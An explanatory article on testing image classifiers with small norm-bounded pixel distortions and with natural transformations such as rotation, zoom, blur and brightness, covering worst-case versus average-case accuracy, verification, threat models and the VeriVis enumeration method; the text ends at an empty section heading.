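# Testing neural networks with small norm-bounded distortions and with natural transformations such as zoom and blur

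## What is a perturbation family, and what does a test with one show?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes in a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". The ordinary way to test one is to show it labelled pictures it was not trained on and count the correct answers. In robustness testing, the tester also changes each picture in a way that should not affect the correct label, then counts again. The set of changed versions that a test allows for a given picture is its *perturbation family*. Most of the research uses two kinds of family. In the first, every pixel may change by a tiny amount, in any pattern. In the second, the tester applies a recognisable operation, such as zoom, blur, rotation or brightening, at a strength within some range.

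Small norm-bounded distortions and natural transformations both cause networks to make errors. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, show a photograph of a three-toed sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 to each pixel, the classifier labels it "race car", again with more than 99% confidence. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, produced errors with only small rotations and sideways shifts. Newer and larger models have the same problem. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found the models generally non-robust.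 In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), models that answer questions about pictures changed their answer in response to 4 to 9% of simple visual changes on average, depending on the model.

The two kinds of test developed in separate literatures, so comparing them requires a common vocabulary. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, still describes them as distinct lines of work.

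### Pictures, losses and norms

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes that much of this research relies on. Each picture is 32 pixels by 32 and is stored as 3,072 bytes, with 1,024 red values followed by 1,024 green and 1,024 blue. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which is why limits on distortion appear as fractions such as 8/255. Below, x stands for the whole list and y for the correct label.

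A classifier f turns the 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. Under the usual choice, cross-entropy, it is near zero when the network puts almost all its confidence on the right class and large when it puts little there. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to lower the loss. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* that an attack instead holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. The attack is guided by the *gradient* of the loss with respect to the picture, another list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises for a small increase in one colour value.

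A *norm* measures the size of a change as a single number. Suppose a picture has three grey pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, and a changed version has values 103, 146 and 200. The change is (3, −4, 0). Its l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, which is 4 here. Its l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. Changing all three pixels by 4 gives an l-infinity norm of 4 and an l2 norm of about 6.9. Changing only one pixel by 5 gives 5 in both norms. A test that allows an l-infinity norm of at most 4 therefore includes (4, 4, 4) and excludes (5, 0, 0), while a test that allows an l2 norm of at most 5 does the reverse.

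### Two families in one notation

A *norm ball* contains every picture of the form

x′ = x + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where d is a list as long as the picture and ε (epsilon) is the *radius*. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, set the radius for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. On the scale from 0 to 255, the l-infinity limit lets every colour value move by up to eight steps. The l2 limit comes to 127.5 steps, which a distortion may spend almost entirely on one colour value or spread over all 3,072 at a little more than two steps each.

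For natural transformations, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, write

x′ = T(x; c), with c in C,

where T is the operation, c its parameter or parameters, and C the range that the test allows. Brightening is about the simplest case. *DeepTest* (2017), a study of driving networks, treats it as one number added to every pixel value. Rotation combined with shifting takes three numbers in the work of Engstrom and colleagues: an angle θ and two shifts, δu and δv. With the centre of the picture as the origin, the pixel at position (u, v) moves to

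(u cos θ − v sin θ + δu, u sin θ + v cos θ + δv).

Most pixels land between grid points, so the program fills the new grid by interpolating between neighbouring values.

Pei and colleagues point out that the norm ball also fits their notation, with T(x; c) = x + c, where c is a list of numbers as long as the picture and C contains every c whose norm is within the budget. Formally, the families differ in how many numbers the tester can choose. A distortion of a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072, while a brightness change has one and a rotation with a shift has three. This count determines whether a computer can try every member of the family.

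### The correct answer must stay the same

Testing with either family assumes that the correct label is still y, whichever member the tester picks. If the label can change, the count of errors is meaningless because it may include correct answers. For example, a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a network that answers "9" is correct.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines an *adversarial example* as a changed input close to an original that the network classified correctly. A human gives both inputs the same label, but the network does not. Testers cannot ask a human about every member of a family, so they substitute a rule for deciding whether the label still holds. For pixel distortions, the rule is that the changed input must be a small distance from the original. For transformations, the rule is common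 sense about the operation. Huang and colleagues give the example of adding rain to a road scene, which should not change how a driver steers.

The field adopted the distance rule as a stand-in for visual similarity, Engstrom and colleagues explain, because a rigorous definition of similarity would require a formal account of human perception. A small norm guarantees similarity well enough, but the rule excludes some similar pictures. A slightly rotated picture looks much the same to a person and can still be far from the original in any of the usual norms. The common-sense rule can fail when the distortion is strong. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, note that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change of brightness does. If fog hides the object completely, a wrong answer is no evidence against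 the network. Each family therefore needs its own argument for how large a radius or parameter range a test can use before this happens.

### Choosing the family and choosing the search

A perturbation family defines which changes a test allows, but the tester still has to choose which ones to try. The tester can draw changes at random, or fix a few in advance, and report the share of correct answers, which is called *average-case accuracy*. Or the tester can search for the most damaging change for each picture. *Worst-case accuracy* is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under every change in the family.

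Random draws and a deliberate search for errors can each be used with either family, which makes four possible tests, and all four have been run on CIFAR-10. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, tested a network with standard training, which scored 94.38% on unchanged pictures, on distortions from the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. They drew 100 random distortions for each picture and separately ran an attack that follows the gradient. Engstrom and colleagues tested a different standard network, which scored 92.62% on unchanged pictures, on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels in each direction. They drew these at random and then searched a grid of angles and shifts for one that caused an error.

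| Perturbation family | Accuracy, random draw | Accuracy, worst case found |
|---|---|---|
| Norm ball (l-infinity, radius 8/255) | 91.31% | 1.25% |
| Transformation (rotation and shift) | 60.93% | 2.80% |

Because the rows come from different networks, only the large differences between them are informative. Under random sampling, rotations do far more harm than pixel distortions, leaving accuracy at 60.93% compared with 91.31%. Under a worst-case search, both networks fail almost completely, at 2.80% for rotation and 1.25% for pixel distortion. These comparisons keep the type of search fixed. Comparing random rotation with worst-case pixel distortion would make pixel distortions look much more dangerous, while comparing random pixel distortion with worst-case rotation would suggest the opposite. Both of those comparisons change the family and the search at once, so they can't show which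 change made the difference.

The same confusion can affect any comparison of random blur with worst-case pixel noise, and the standard benchmarks make that comparison easy to draw. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 types of corruption, four of them blurs, each at five severity levels, and they score a network by averaging over all of them. They define *corruption robustness* as the expected accuracy over such corruptions and contrast it with adversarial robustness, the lowest accuracy over small additive distortions. RobustBench also averages over corruptions but uses a set of attacks to test norm-bounded distortions. A network's two scores there are on a diagonal of the table because they differ both in the type of distortion and in whether they measure the average or the worst case.

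Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula for adversarial robustness puts the minimum outside the probability, so, read literally, it uses a single distortion for all pictures. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy with a separate distortion for each picture, which is the stricter test that attacks normally carry out.

An average also depends on how its cases are weighted. Hendrycks and Dietterich would like the weights to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, but their benchmark weights the five severity levels of each corruption equally, even though real fog is not equally common at every severity. A worst-case measure needs no weights, but it treats a failure that almost never occurs by chance the same as a common one.

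Robey and colleagues used an intermediate measure, the share of pictures on which the network is right for at least 99% of random distortions. Their standard network scored 79.17% on this measure and 1.25% in the worst case. So for roughly 78% of the pictures, nearly every random distortion was harmless, but the attack still found a harmful one. The failures occupy a very small part of the ball, so random sampling will mostly miss them.

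### Testing and verification

The figures under "worst case found" come from searches, which can miss failures. For example, a network may withstand a quick attack that takes one step along the gradient but fail against a slower one that optimises the distortion over many steps. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) distinguish testing from verification. *Testing* means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, while *verification* means giving a convincing argument that the system will not misbehave anywhere in a wide range of conditions, including those nobody has tried. If testing finds n inputs that cause failure, then at least n such inputs exist, which gives a lower bound on the failure rate. A security guarantee needs an upper bound, a reason to believe that at most n inputs fail, because an attacker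 can send inputs that the tester never tried.

Papers on robustness usually report accuracy instead of failures, which swaps the upper and lower bounds. An attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a *certificate*, a proof that no change in the family alters the answer on a given picture, contributes to a lower bound. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40 of 100 pictures and a proof method certifies 35 of the others. Worst-case accuracy then lies between 35% and 60%, with the remaining 25 pictures undecided. Croce and colleagues report only the upper bound in their ranking because, they say, lower bounds often underestimate robustness significantly, especially for networks trained without certification.

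That choice is defensible only if the attacks are strong. Kohli and colleagues recall that many models looked robust against weak attacks and then showed essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask evaluators to adapt the attack to the particular defence, with full access to it. Even then, the result is an upper bound, unless the family is small enough for a computer to try every distinct member. Trying them all and finding no failure proves that no member of the family makes the network fail on that picture. Pei and colleagues used this to verify networks against rotation, blur and other operations without examining the networks' internals.

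When a tester draws perturbations at random, the measured average approaches the true average for the chosen distribution as the number of draws grows, and the tester can state a margin of error in both directions. Random draws provide much less information about the worst case. Any error found counts against the network, but even if there are none, the network may still fail on perturbations that were not drawn.

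A proof has limits too. Pei and colleagues call a network *locally safe* on a picture if it behaves correctly for every parameter value in the range, and *globally safe* if this holds for all pictures. Certificates establish only local safety. Goodfellow and Papernot argue that nobody can list all the pictures around which the answer should stay constant, because nobody can imagine every future natural input.

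They also object to the neighbourhood itself, calling the usual choice "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". Researchers favour small norm balls because people agree that everything inside a small enough ball belongs to the same class. The full region where the class stays the same is presumably larger, less regular and harder to define. A network that fails inside the ball therefore has a real defect, but one that passes may still fail elsewhere in that region. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to small norm-bounded distortions is necessary but not sufficient. Rotation, blur and brightening reach further into the part of the region outside the ball, but only along the few directions that their parameters describe.

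## Which changes does each family contain, and which failures does it represent?

The distance between a picture and its transformed version depends on both the picture and the transformation. Pei and colleagues sort common transformations into three groups by how a program computes each new pixel, and the distance behaves differently in each group.

In a *point transformation*, the new value depends only on the old value at the same position. Brightening a 32 by 32 colour picture by 20 levels changes all 3,072 values by 20, so the l2 distance is (20/255) × √3072, or about 4.35. The usual l2 radius is 0.5. Brightening by 8 levels or fewer stays inside the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255, so the two families overlap. A change of contrast multiplies each value by a constant. If the brightest value is 200, a factor of 1.04 changes no value by more than 8 and also stays inside. (These figures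 assume that no value reaches 255, where the program would have to cut it off.)

A blur is a *convolution*, which computes each new value from a neighbourhood of old ones. A three-pixel box blur replaces each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours in the row, so 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 becomes 0, 0, 85, 170, 255, 255. The two pixels at the edge change by 85 levels, over ten times the 8 levels that a ball of radius 8 allows. The blur changes the pixels beside a sharp edge by a third of the edge's height, so a single edge of more than 24 levels puts the blurred picture outside that ball. On a smooth ramp such as 100, 104, 108, 112, the same blur changes only the end values.

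*Geometric transformations* such as zoom, rotation and shifting give each pixel a value taken from another position in the picture. A 1% zoom of a picture 224 pixels wide moves the outermost pixels, about 112 pixels from the centre, by about one pixel and hardly moves those near the centre. Where black meets white near the border, a pixel's value can change by the full 255 levels. In a picture 32 pixels wide, the same zoom moves the outermost pixels by only about 0.15 of a pixel, but interpolation across a black-to-white edge still changes a value by about 39 levels.

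The table gives distances for a 32 by 32 colour picture. For the last two rows, the left half of the picture is black and the right half is white.

| Change | Largest change to one value (limit 8) | l2 distance (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten by 2 levels | 2 | 0.43 |
| Brighten by 8 levels | 8 | 1.74 |
| Add or subtract 8 levels at random | 8 | 1.74 |
| Brighten by 20 levels | 20 | 4.35 |
| Three-pixel blur along the rows | 85 | 4.62 |
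| Shift sideways by one pixel | 255 | 9.80 |

Real photographs have softer edges, but the distances are still large. Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, applied a range of changes to a portrait of Einstein and measured the average squared change per pixel. It was 308 or 309 for a brightness shift, a blur and added noise; 577 and 590 for two slight rotations; 694 for zooming out; and 871 and 873 for small sideways shifts. The largest pixel change in a picture is at least the square root of this average. The square root of 308 is about 17.5 levels, so all of these pictures lie outside an l-infinity ball of radius 8. The zoomed and shifted versions had the largest errors, yet Wang and Bovik judged their loss of visible quality negligible.

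### The shape of each family

A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each colour value. An l-infinity ball is then a cube centred on the original picture, with 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10, and an l2 ball is round. Both extend a short way in every direction. A transformation with one continuous parameter traces a curve that starts at the original, and rotation combined with horizontal and vertical shifts traces a three-dimensional surface. Brightening follows a straight line, which leaves the cube at the corner where every value has risen by 8.

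Most other curves bend. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) tracked one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign while simulating a 10-degree camera turn, and the pixel went from black to white and then to grey. A small ball around the original picture contains only the start of such a curve. In the 32-pixel picture with a black-to-white edge at its border, a zoom of about 0.2% is enough to move the image outside the l-infinity ball.

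The ball consists almost entirely of pictures that no zoom or blur produces. Blurring, zooming or rotating a picture leaves the inside of a uniform grey patch unchanged, and brightening shifts all the patch's pixels by the same amount. The ball also contains every version in which each pixel of the patch goes up or down independently, which looks like fine speckle. The ball is a cube with 2^3072 corners, one for each way of adding or subtracting 8 levels at every position, and all the values move in the same direction at only two of them.

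Those corners all have the same norm, although a person would tell them apart. Wang and Bovik made one version of a picture by adding 20 levels to every pixel, and another by randomly adding or subtracting 20 levels at each pixel. The two versions are the same distance from the original under all the usual norms. On an index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the brightened version scored 0.982 and the speckled one 0.403.

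Enlarging the ball until it also contains the transformation can make it too large to be useful. For the one-pixel shift in the table, the l-infinity radius would have to be 255 levels, and a ball of that size contains every possible picture. Durand and colleagues raise the same objection for camera movements. A ball large enough to contain all the resulting pictures also contains so many others that a proof covering the whole ball is too loose to establish anything about the network.

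The contrast between a thin curve and a full ball has exceptions, such as random noise. *Beyond Lp Norms*, by Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, collects 24 physical transformations in five groups (geometric changes, noise, blur, brightness and contrast, and weather). Most have only a few parameters. Random noise has a single strength setting, but each draw also picks a separate value for every pixel, so it can vary in as many directions as the ball does.

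### Who or what could make the change

Taken literally, a norm ball describes an attacker who can edit the image file after the camera records it and before the network reads it, changing each colour value separately and by as little as one level. Pei and colleagues consider an attacker who can alter arbitrary pixels often unrealistic, and prefer to define an attacker's abilities as a list of transformations. Someone who can only tilt a road sign or move it slightly controls a few numbers, such as its angle and position, while the camera and the interpolation determine all the pixels.

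Many transformations occur without an attacker. Engstrom and colleagues stress that objects in real photographs are often off-centre or slightly turned. Durand and colleagues tested a network that recognises runways under uncertainty about the position and angle of the aircraft's camera. Fog, rain and a badly focused lens also alter images without an attacker. Average-case accuracy is the natural measure for changes with such causes.

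A worst-case search can be useful even when nobody is attacking the system. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while a deliberate search may find one. Whether such a rare failure matters depends on how often people use the system and how much harm an error does.

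### The case against the small ball

Much of the work on norm balls claims a security purpose. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether any real attacker fits the rules this work had adopted. Under those rules, the attacker receives a random picture from the data and may add a distortion of limited norm. They found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences. They then listed five kinds of attacker, from most to least restricted, and looked for a real product or service that each would want to attack.

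| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that no human can detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks ordinary to a human | A disguised visitor who must pass a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Any input that carries a certain content | An advertisement in a spam email |
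| Any input at all | A face shown to a stolen phone |

Small norm-bounded distortions come closest to the first row, the only one without an example. The pirates in the second row have to evade software that recognises the broadcast, but their viewers want them to succeed and will tolerate visible changes. Real pirates crop the video or film a television screen, which are natural transformations that a person would easily notice.

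Papers on defences often describe an attacker who alters a stop sign very slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues respond that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both are easier, require no knowledge of machine learning, and work from any angle and in any light. Carmakers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows signs over. If a network makes some errors on ordinary pictures, an attacker can also submit unaltered pictures until the network gets one wrong. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed increased the error rate on unaltered pictures, which makes this attack easier.

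Their objection holds even if the attacker wants to go unnoticed, because the rules forbid many changes that a person would barely see, such as a one-pixel shift.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a set of pictures of handwritten digits. They took the strongest defence then known, which was designed for l-infinity distortions of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed only background pixels, by any amount. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to cause an error. The designers had never claimed that the defence would withstand either attack, so the experiment does not refute it, but it does show that the defence gives little protection against an attacker who only has to keep the digit legible.

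Much of this criticism also applies to natural transformations, since a vandal is not limited to rotations of 30 degrees or pixel changes of 8 levels. But rotations also occur without a vandal, so testing a range of them is useful even if no attacker would stay within it.

### The ball as a minimum requirement

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, gives a different reason for studying norm balls. He calls them a toy game for basic research and agrees that they do not model real security problems. He says their purpose is to supply labels cheaply, since every picture in the ball keeps the label of the original and nobody has to pay people to label the attack pictures. On this view, it does not matter whether a person would notice the change, and the radius should be as large as possible without making the original label wrong. Goodfellow favours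 the l-infinity norm for pictures because it prevents the attacker from concentrating the whole change on a few pixels, for example to erase one stroke of a digit.

Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm ball is a highly limited model of real threats, but they think a network that fails inside the ball will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic conditions too. The ball's exact definition also lets researchers compare defences on equal terms. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still defend the ball as a meaningful minimum condition for image classifiers, and add that even this simple problem remains largely unsolved.

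The strength of the reply depends on the attacker. Let A be the norm ball and B the set of pictures that a given attacker can submit. If B contains all of A, then worst-case accuracy over B can't be higher than over A, because every failure in A is also in B. This applies to the video pirate, who can change the file in any way that preserves its content, including by up to 8 levels per value, and can therefore use any failure inside the ball.

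When the person can only tilt a sign, B does not contain A, so the inference does not hold. A network could fail on speckle that no camera angle produces and still read the sign correctly at every angle. Here "almost certainly" is an empirical claim about networks, so it needs evidence from tests on both families.

Meeting a minimum requirement can also reduce accuracy on unchanged pictures. Goodfellow compares two networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One has a defence against l-infinity distortions, and the other is undefended but more accurate on unchanged pictures. If all errors are equally bad, the defended network is the better choice only when at least about 7.1% of the inputs are attacks of the kind he tested. A stronger attack could lower the defended network's accuracy and raise that threshold.

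## Why can small distortions not be enumerated, when many zooms and blurs can?

A picture file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so only finitely many pictures of a given size exist, and every perturbation family is finite. In principle, a computer could try every member of any family. Whether it can in practice depends on how fast the number of members grows with the size of the picture, and that number grows much faster for the norm ball than for most natural transformations.

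### Counting the ball

In the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 picture, each of the 3,072 colour values can rise or fall by up to 8 levels or stay the same, which gives 17 options. The values change independently, so the ball contains 17^3072 pictures, or about 10^3780. A machine that had tested a trillion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^30 of them.

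A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With a radius of 4/255, each value has 9 settings, which gives 9^150528 pictures, or about 10^143640. This is far more than in the CIFAR-10 ball, despite the smaller radius, because the number of values is in the exponent. For the same reason, reducing the radius does little to make enumeration feasible. Even a radius of 1/255, the smallest that allows any change, leaves 3^3072 versions of a CIFAR-10 picture, or about 10^1466.

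These figures are slightly too high for real pictures, because a value of 0 cannot fall and a value of 255 cannot rise. The extreme case is a CIFAR-10 picture in which every value is 0 or 255. Each value then has 9 possible settings under a radius of 8/255, and the ball still contains about 10^2931 pictures.

For the l2 ball the settings do not simply multiply, since a large change to one value uses up the budget for the others. Its volume gives a good estimate instead. On the scale from 0 to 255, the usual radius of 0.5 is 127.5 levels. Pictures are the points with whole-number coordinates, and there is one such point for each unit of volume, so the number of pictures is roughly

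π^1536 / 1536! × 127.5^3072,

which is about 10^3000. Cutting off at black and white lowers this too, without bringing it anywhere near a number that a computer could work through.

An exhaustive test at radius 8/255 could cover about seven colour values, a little over two pixels. Each value can rise or fall by up to 8 levels, which gives it 17 settings, so seven values have 17^7, or about 410 million, combinations. Testing them all would take four weeks at 5.9 milliseconds per picture, a speed that Pei and colleagues measured for a large classifier. Brightening or darkening the whole picture by up to 8 levels produces only 17 pictures, because the tester sets one number for the whole picture.

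### From a continuous range to a finite list

A rotation angle or zoom factor can take infinitely many values, but VeriVis, a program by Pei and colleagues, can test every different picture that these transformations produce from an original. It can do this because it rounds the results. When a rotation moves a pixel between grid points, VeriVis rounds its position to the nearest one. When a change of contrast turns a pixel's value into 143.7, the program rounds it to 144. Two angles that differ very slightly therefore often produce the same picture, and a single test covers both.

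*Critical parameter values* are the values that the tester has to try. Any value between two neighbouring critical values gives the same picture as one of them. For brightness, the critical values are whole numbers, since adding 3.2 levels and rounding has the same effect as adding 3. The range from −100 to 100 contains 200 of them besides zero. For contrast, a pixel value n becomes m when the factor is about m/n, so at most 256 × 256 fractions matter. Many are duplicates, such as 1/2 and 2/4, or lie outside the range, and Pei and colleagues end up with 32,512 for factors between 0.5 and 2. A box blur averages over a square whose side is a whole number of pixels, so sides from 2 to 10 give nine blurs.

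VeriVis builds the list pixel by pixel:

1. It finds every grid position to which the transformation can link the pixel, and solves for the parameter value at which each link occurs.
2. For each link, it goes through the values that the new pixel can take, and solves for the parameter value that produces each one.
3. It keeps the solutions that lie within the allowed range, and sorts them once it has dealt with the last pixel.

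Only the pixel positions matter for rotation and zoom, and only the pixel values matter for brightness and contrast. VeriVis then makes one image for each entry on the list and runs the network on it.

The maximum length of the list depends on the transformation, the range and the size of the picture, not on the network. A network with a million neurons therefore needs the same number of tests as one with a thousand, although each test takes longer.

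### Rotating a picture

Critical angles are harder to list than brightness levels because they are unevenly spaced. In a picture of three by three pixels with the middle pixel at (0, 0), the pixel at (1, 0) moves along a circle of radius 1 as the picture turns. Its rounded position changes only where the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. At 30 degrees, the pixel reaches (0.87, 0.5) and its rounded position becomes (1, 1). Just after 60 degrees, the rounded position becomes (0, 1). A corner pixel starts further from the centre and first changes position at about 24.3 degrees. Over a full turn, the nine pixels change position at only 16 different angles, and all rotations between two neighbouring angles give the same picture.

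If a pixel starts at (i, j) and meets a halfway line at (i′, j′), the angle c of the crossing follows from

cos c = (ii′ + jj′) / (√(i² + j²) × √(i′² + j′²)).

(Pei and colleagues print the numerator as ij + i′j′, which must be a misprint, since it would put the first crossing in the example at 64 degrees instead of 30.)

Researchers in discrete geometry had already studied these angles. Nouvel and Rémila, in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, call them *hinge angles* and show that a picture with a radius of m pixels has fewer than 8m³ of them. Three whole numbers identify a hinge angle: the two coordinates of a pixel and the number of the line that it crosses. Each has at most about 2m possible values, which gives the bound. Thibault, Kenmochi and Sugimoto (2008), in *Computing admissible rotation angles*, use the fact that all the angles between two consecutive hinge angles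 produce the same digital picture, which makes the list sufficient for testing.

The picture at a hinge angle can differ from the pictures on either side. At exactly 30 degrees in the example, the pixel that started at (1, 0) has changed its rounded position, but the pixel opposite it has not, because the rule rounds both 0.5 and −0.5 up. Nouvel and Rémila therefore count twice as many results as hinge angles. A complete test has to try each hinge angle and one angle inside each gap, which doubles the work but doesn't change its rate of growth.

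Pei and colleagues give a maximum of 95,496 critical angles for a 224-by-224-pixel picture rotated by up to 2 degrees either way. A rough calculation gives nearly the same number. The average pixel is about 86 pixels from the centre, so over the whole 4 degrees it travels about 6 pixels and crosses about 7.6 halfway lines. All 50,176 pixels together make about 382,000 crossings. Pixels a quarter turn apart cross at the same angle, so there are about a quarter as many different angles, or 95,600. (The paper's introduction gives 95,496 for a 299-pixel picture, but its results table gives 225,552 at that size, which agrees with the calculation.) For a CIFAR-10 picture, the same calculation gives fewer than 300 angles, compared with 10^3780 members of the ball.

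### How the counts grow

Pei and colleagues express the growth in terms of n, the number of pixels. An entry such as O(n²) in the table means the count grows no faster than a constant times n². Shear slants the picture, like pushing the top of a deck of cards sideways. The counts are for a 224-pixel picture, and the times are for VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, on a laptop with one graphics card.

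| Transformation | Range | Versions to test | Time per picture (seconds) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur | side of 2 to 10 pixels | 9 | 1.4 | O(n) |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 levels | 200 | 5.0 | O(1) |
| Shift | up to 10 pixels | 400 | 8.6 | O(n) |
| Contrast | factor of 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225.3 | O(1) |
| Rotation | up to 2 degrees | 95,496 | 714.5 | O(n²) |
| Zoom | up to 1% | 244,036 | 1,798.9 | O(n²) |
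| Shear | up to 1% | 250,000 | 1,863.5 | O(n³) |

The number of distinct rotations is bounded because each of the picture's n pixels can pass through at most n positions, so at most n² changes of position can occur. For blur, the square cannot be larger than the picture, so it has at most n possible side lengths. Brightness and contrast act on 256 possible values whatever the size of the picture, so their counts do not grow with n.

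These are upper limits, and the true counts often grow more slowly. When the side of the picture goes from 224 to 299 pixels, n² rises by a factor of 3.2, but the number of rotations rises by a factor of only 2.4, which fits the bound that Nouvel and Rémila derived. The number of shears rises by a factor of 3.2, while the n³ limit rises by a factor of 5.7. For the ball of radius 8/255, adding one colour pixel multiplies the count by 17³, or 4,913.

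Testing an ordinary zoom takes far fewer than 244,036 pictures. VeriVis reaches that total because it scales the width and the height separately, with 494 critical factors for each (494² = 244,036), so most of the pictures are slightly stretched in one direction. A zoom that keeps the proportions of a square picture uses the same factor for both and has about 494 distinct results, which VGG-19 could process in under four seconds at the same speed.

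The nine blurs depend on a similar choice. A Gaussian blur, which weights nearby pixels more heavily than distant ones, can have any width. Rounding also leaves a finite number of results here, but many more than nine.

### What VeriVis found

Pei and colleagues ran VeriVis on 15 systems: six ImageNet classifiers, five commercial image-recognition services (including Google's and Amazon's), and four networks that steer a car from camera pictures. They counted a violation whenever transforming a picture changed a classifier's top answer or moved a steering output by more than a set tolerance. They found violations in all 15 systems.

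VGG-19 changed its answer on an average of 25,308 of the 95,496 rotations, and MobileNet, a more compact classifier, on 1,240 of the 244,036 zooms. Each average comes from only ten pictures, and the averages differ widely even between closely related networks. Under shear, VGG-16 averaged 711 violations and VGG-19 averaged 61,593. The violations certainly exist, but ten pictures are too few to rank the networks.

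Each query to a commercial service cost a tenth of a cent and took half a second to a second, so Pei and colleagues tested the services only on transformations with relatively few variants. Trying all 244,036 zooms of one picture would have cost $244.

For one picture, every blur with a side above 6 pixels changed MobileNet's answer. The harmful brightness levels for another picture followed no obvious pattern, so a tester who tried only a few levels could easily have missed them. Widening a transformation's range adds violations faster than it adds tests. When the rotation limit rose from 2 to 3 degrees, the average number of violations for one steering network rose from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1.

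Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on pictures that had caused violations, which reduced the number of violations on other pictures by up to 60.2%. They also built a simple simulation of fog, a mask over the picture with an adjustable blur, and found hundreds of violations in MobileNet, Google's service and a steering network.

VeriVis verified 31.7% of pictures on average, meaning that it tried every version and the answer never changed. This figure is much narrower than it sounds. It covers one network, MobileNet, and four transformations with only three or four versions each:

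| Transformation | Versions | Pictures verified |
|---|---|---|
| Median blur (middle value of the neighbourhood) | 4 | 28.5% |
| Erosion (darkest value of the neighbourhood) | 4 | 34.6% |
| Dilation (brightest value of the neighbourhood) | 4 | 31.0% |
| Reflection | 3 | 32.8% |

MobileNet's accuracy on unchanged pictures was 70.7%. Three or four changes were enough to alter its answer on about two-thirds of the pictures, although two of the three reflections turn the photograph upside down, which is a harsh test of a network trained on upright ones. Pei and colleagues report that the share of verified pictures falls as the lists get longer. Verification compares the network's answers with its own answer on the original, so a picture that the network consistently gets wrong also passes, and the 31.7% is therefore not a worst-case accuracy.

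These four rows come from all 100,000 pictures in the ImageNet test set. Running VGG-19 on every listed zoom of those pictures would have taken the laptop 5.7 years.

### Did enumeration find 64.8 times as many failures?

Pei and colleagues report that VeriVis found up to 64.8 times more violations than a gradient-based method when they varied brightness. They compared the two methods on MobileNet and one of the steering networks, and conclude that gradient methods often miss many violations.

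The ratio is a poor measure of how good the gradient method is at its own task. VeriVis tries all 200 brightness levels and counts every harmful one, with an average of 23.2 per picture for MobileNet and 35.6 for the steering network. A gradient search follows one path towards a higher loss and can stop as soon as it finds an error. Even if it succeeded on every picture, finding exactly one violation in each, VeriVis would still find about 23 or 36 times as many. Worst-case accuracy depends only on whether a picture has at least one violation, while average-case accuracy depends on how many it has. With 23.2 harmful levels out of 200, a randomly chosen brightness level changes MobileNet's answer about 12% of the time.

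Still, 64.8 is more than 36, so if the ratio uses the same averages, the gradient method found between 0.36 and 0.55 violations per picture and must have found none in many of them. Some of those pictures may have had no harmful brightness level to find. A fairer comparison would count how often the gradient search found a violation in the pictures where VeriVis found one, but the paper does not report this. A gradient search could plausibly do badly here, since the harmful levels are scattered along the range and following the slope can lead to the wrong place. But trying all 200 levels takes only five seconds, so there is no reason to use a gradient for brightness.

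### Where enumeration stops working

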